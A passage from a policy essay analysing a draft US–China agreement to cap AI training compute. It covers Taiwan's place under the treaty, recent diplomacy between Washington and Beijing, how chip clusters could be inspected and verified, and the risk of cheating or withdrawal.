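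The draft agreements propose copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear energy. By their account, Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the agency.

The precedent shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without anyone recognising it as a state. But the three-way agreement dates from 1971, and China joined the IAEA only in 1984, so Beijing had no vote on it. In the proposed AI agreement, China would have a veto from the first day. Taiwan's nuclear plants also mattered little to other countries' economies, whereas both founders want its chips.

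Article VI would require members to refuse AI chips and machines to anyone "outside a Party State". If members counted Taiwan as outside, ASML normally could not sell TSMC the machines it needs. If they counted it as part of China, as Beijing would want, every sale of a machine to TSMC would still need the consent of both founders. China could then withhold its consent to pressure Taiwan or to help its own chipmaker, SMIC. The council could also limit TSMC's output without consulting Taiwan's government.

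The agreement would need to protect Taiwan against this, for example by giving TSMC's machines standing approval as long as its factories passed inspection. Taiwan would also want a say in choosing the inspectors, since Chinese officials could use inspections to learn how TSMC makes its chips. Many Taiwanese think the world's dependence on TSMC helps protect them from a Chinese attack, so they would be wary of any agreement that reduced that dependence. The United States would have to bargain on Taiwan's behalf, and Taiwan might not trust it to do so.

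### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The proposal was mainly about coordinating national rules and spreading AI to developing countries, and it set no limit on AI training.

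Xi has kept to the same theme since. In July 2026 he warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later offered the BRICS group of emerging economies a shared cloud platform and a community for open-source AI. China's foreign ministry has also repeated that it wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

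These positions fit the November draft badly. A council of two would bypass the UN, and a ban on trade with non-parties would require China to refuse chips to some of the developing countries whose support it wants. The earlier version, which gives every party a vote, is closer to what China says it favours. But China could call for an inclusive body in public and still prefer a private bargain with Washington as an equal.

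Donald Trump was blunter at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", and would not allow it. "SI" stands for superintelligence, but Trump and his officials use the word for AI in general, so their use of it does not mean that they share MIRI's fears. In the same speech, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he said that its bad elements needed careful management.

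When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments nonetheless agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry said the next discussions would take place in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the dialogue to lead to comprehensive rules on AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic systems that made AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on what counted as serious. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the September summit might already be close to the limit of what the relationship could support.

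In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's account was vaguer. Its state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

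The American rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect on the day of that meeting. Yet Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, and they did not appear in China's official summary, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would be a concession on his own schedule, with no commitment from China in return.

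Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their agreement in which the two leaders first issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. In the second stage, their officials set up secure channels and warn each other before large training runs. The incident channel and the statement on military AI resemble parts of these stages. But neither government has announced that it will share figures on its chips or give notice of training runs, the steps that would prepare for a limit on compute.

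### Why chips are not like CFCs

Countries could give up CFCs by paying to switch to other chemicals that did the same work in refrigerators and foam. Nothing else supplies computing power in amounts comparable to AI chips, so a limit on compute would require countries to do without some of it.

Under the November draft, members would give up only some uses of chips. They could keep running existing models, and the technical body could exempt safe projects such as medical software and self-driving cars, even above the upper limit. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore let data centres keep their chips but require slower cables, which would make large training runs impractical.

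This answers much of the objection for hospitals and most businesses. It is a weaker answer for governments and companies that want better models than they have now, and these are the ones that have to be persuaded to accept a limit. Replacing CFCs got cheaper every year, but the more useful AI becomes, the more a country gives up by not improving it.

If the cost of cutting in the ten-state example rose from 5 to 10, a state would be no better off as a member, even if the other nine had all joined, because the trade it gained would only equal the cost. A trade ban that worked at first could therefore stop working later, even if its terms stayed the same.

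The drafters expect fear of superintelligence, rather than a trade ban, to persuade the United States and China. They reason that a leader who believed superintelligence carried even a 10% risk of human extinction would want to stop its development, however much trade that lost. The ban would then only have to bring in other countries. The plan therefore depends on leaders' beliefs, and the drafters concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough.

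### Inspection between rivals

McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that an AI treaty would be much harder to verify than a nuclear one. Nuclear inspectors look for rare and bulky materials, but McBride and Thierer say that AI inspectors would need deep access to a rival's models, data and code, which neither companies nor governments are likely to allow.

The November draft partly avoids the problem by counting chips, which are easier to inspect than models. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and its power lines are visible in satellite images. But for runs between the two limits, developers would have to submit their training code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to their data. The body would share information about the run with both founders, so an American company would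 have reason to worry about what Beijing learned. Under *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It, the agency instead keeps such information to itself unless it finds a violation. That would protect companies better but give each power less evidence of its own.

Small secret sites are harder to deal with. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could pass the upper limit in 12 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence agencies could find one that small, although they think 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to spot. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Still, 1,000 chips would need about eight months to match GPT-4's training computation and more than three years to do five times as much, a level leading developers have since exceeded. Inspectors might miss small breaches but would have a much better chance of catching a serious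 attempt to reach the frontier, at least until better training methods reduced the number of chips needed.

Another difficulty is that China's regulators answer to the Communist Party, which would also be the one to order any secret project. Washington would therefore give little weight to a Chinese agency's assurance that a data centre was following the rules. This is a bigger problem for Trager and colleagues' scheme, which relies on national regulators, than for the November draft, which relies on foreign inspectors and each side's spies. American regulators also take orders from the White House, but American courts, journalists and employees are more likely to expose a violation than their Chinese counterparts. The November draft tries to narrow this gap by offering whistleblowers anonymous channels and asylum, though Chinese engineers would still be taking the greater risk.

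### Slowing one side only

McBride and Thierer think AI safety agreements would hold back the United States and "never bind illiberal nations". They give the example of China, which had recently refused to sign even a non-binding document on the military use of AI. They expect states to cheat when their security is at stake, and conclude that the United States should stay ahead instead of restricting itself.

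Scher and colleagues agree that one country should not stop alone. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. Their draft is meant to make both countries stop together and let each check the other. China's attitude may also be less fixed than McBride and Thierer suggest. If Bessent's account is right, Xi accepted a principle in November 2026 much like those in the document China had refused to sign. But the principle is easy to accept, since nobody can check compliance and neither country has to give up any chips.

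The United States and China are most likely to stop cooperating when one of them wants to leave. A member has to give a year's notice, and during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. That might work for a small country, but neither power would be likely to give up its whole AI industry to comply with a treaty, and the other could hardly force it to.

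Scher and colleagues suggest some stronger guarantees that they left out of the draft. Each country could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Either would make leaving much less attractive, but would also give a rival control over computers that hospitals, banks and armed forces would by then depend on.
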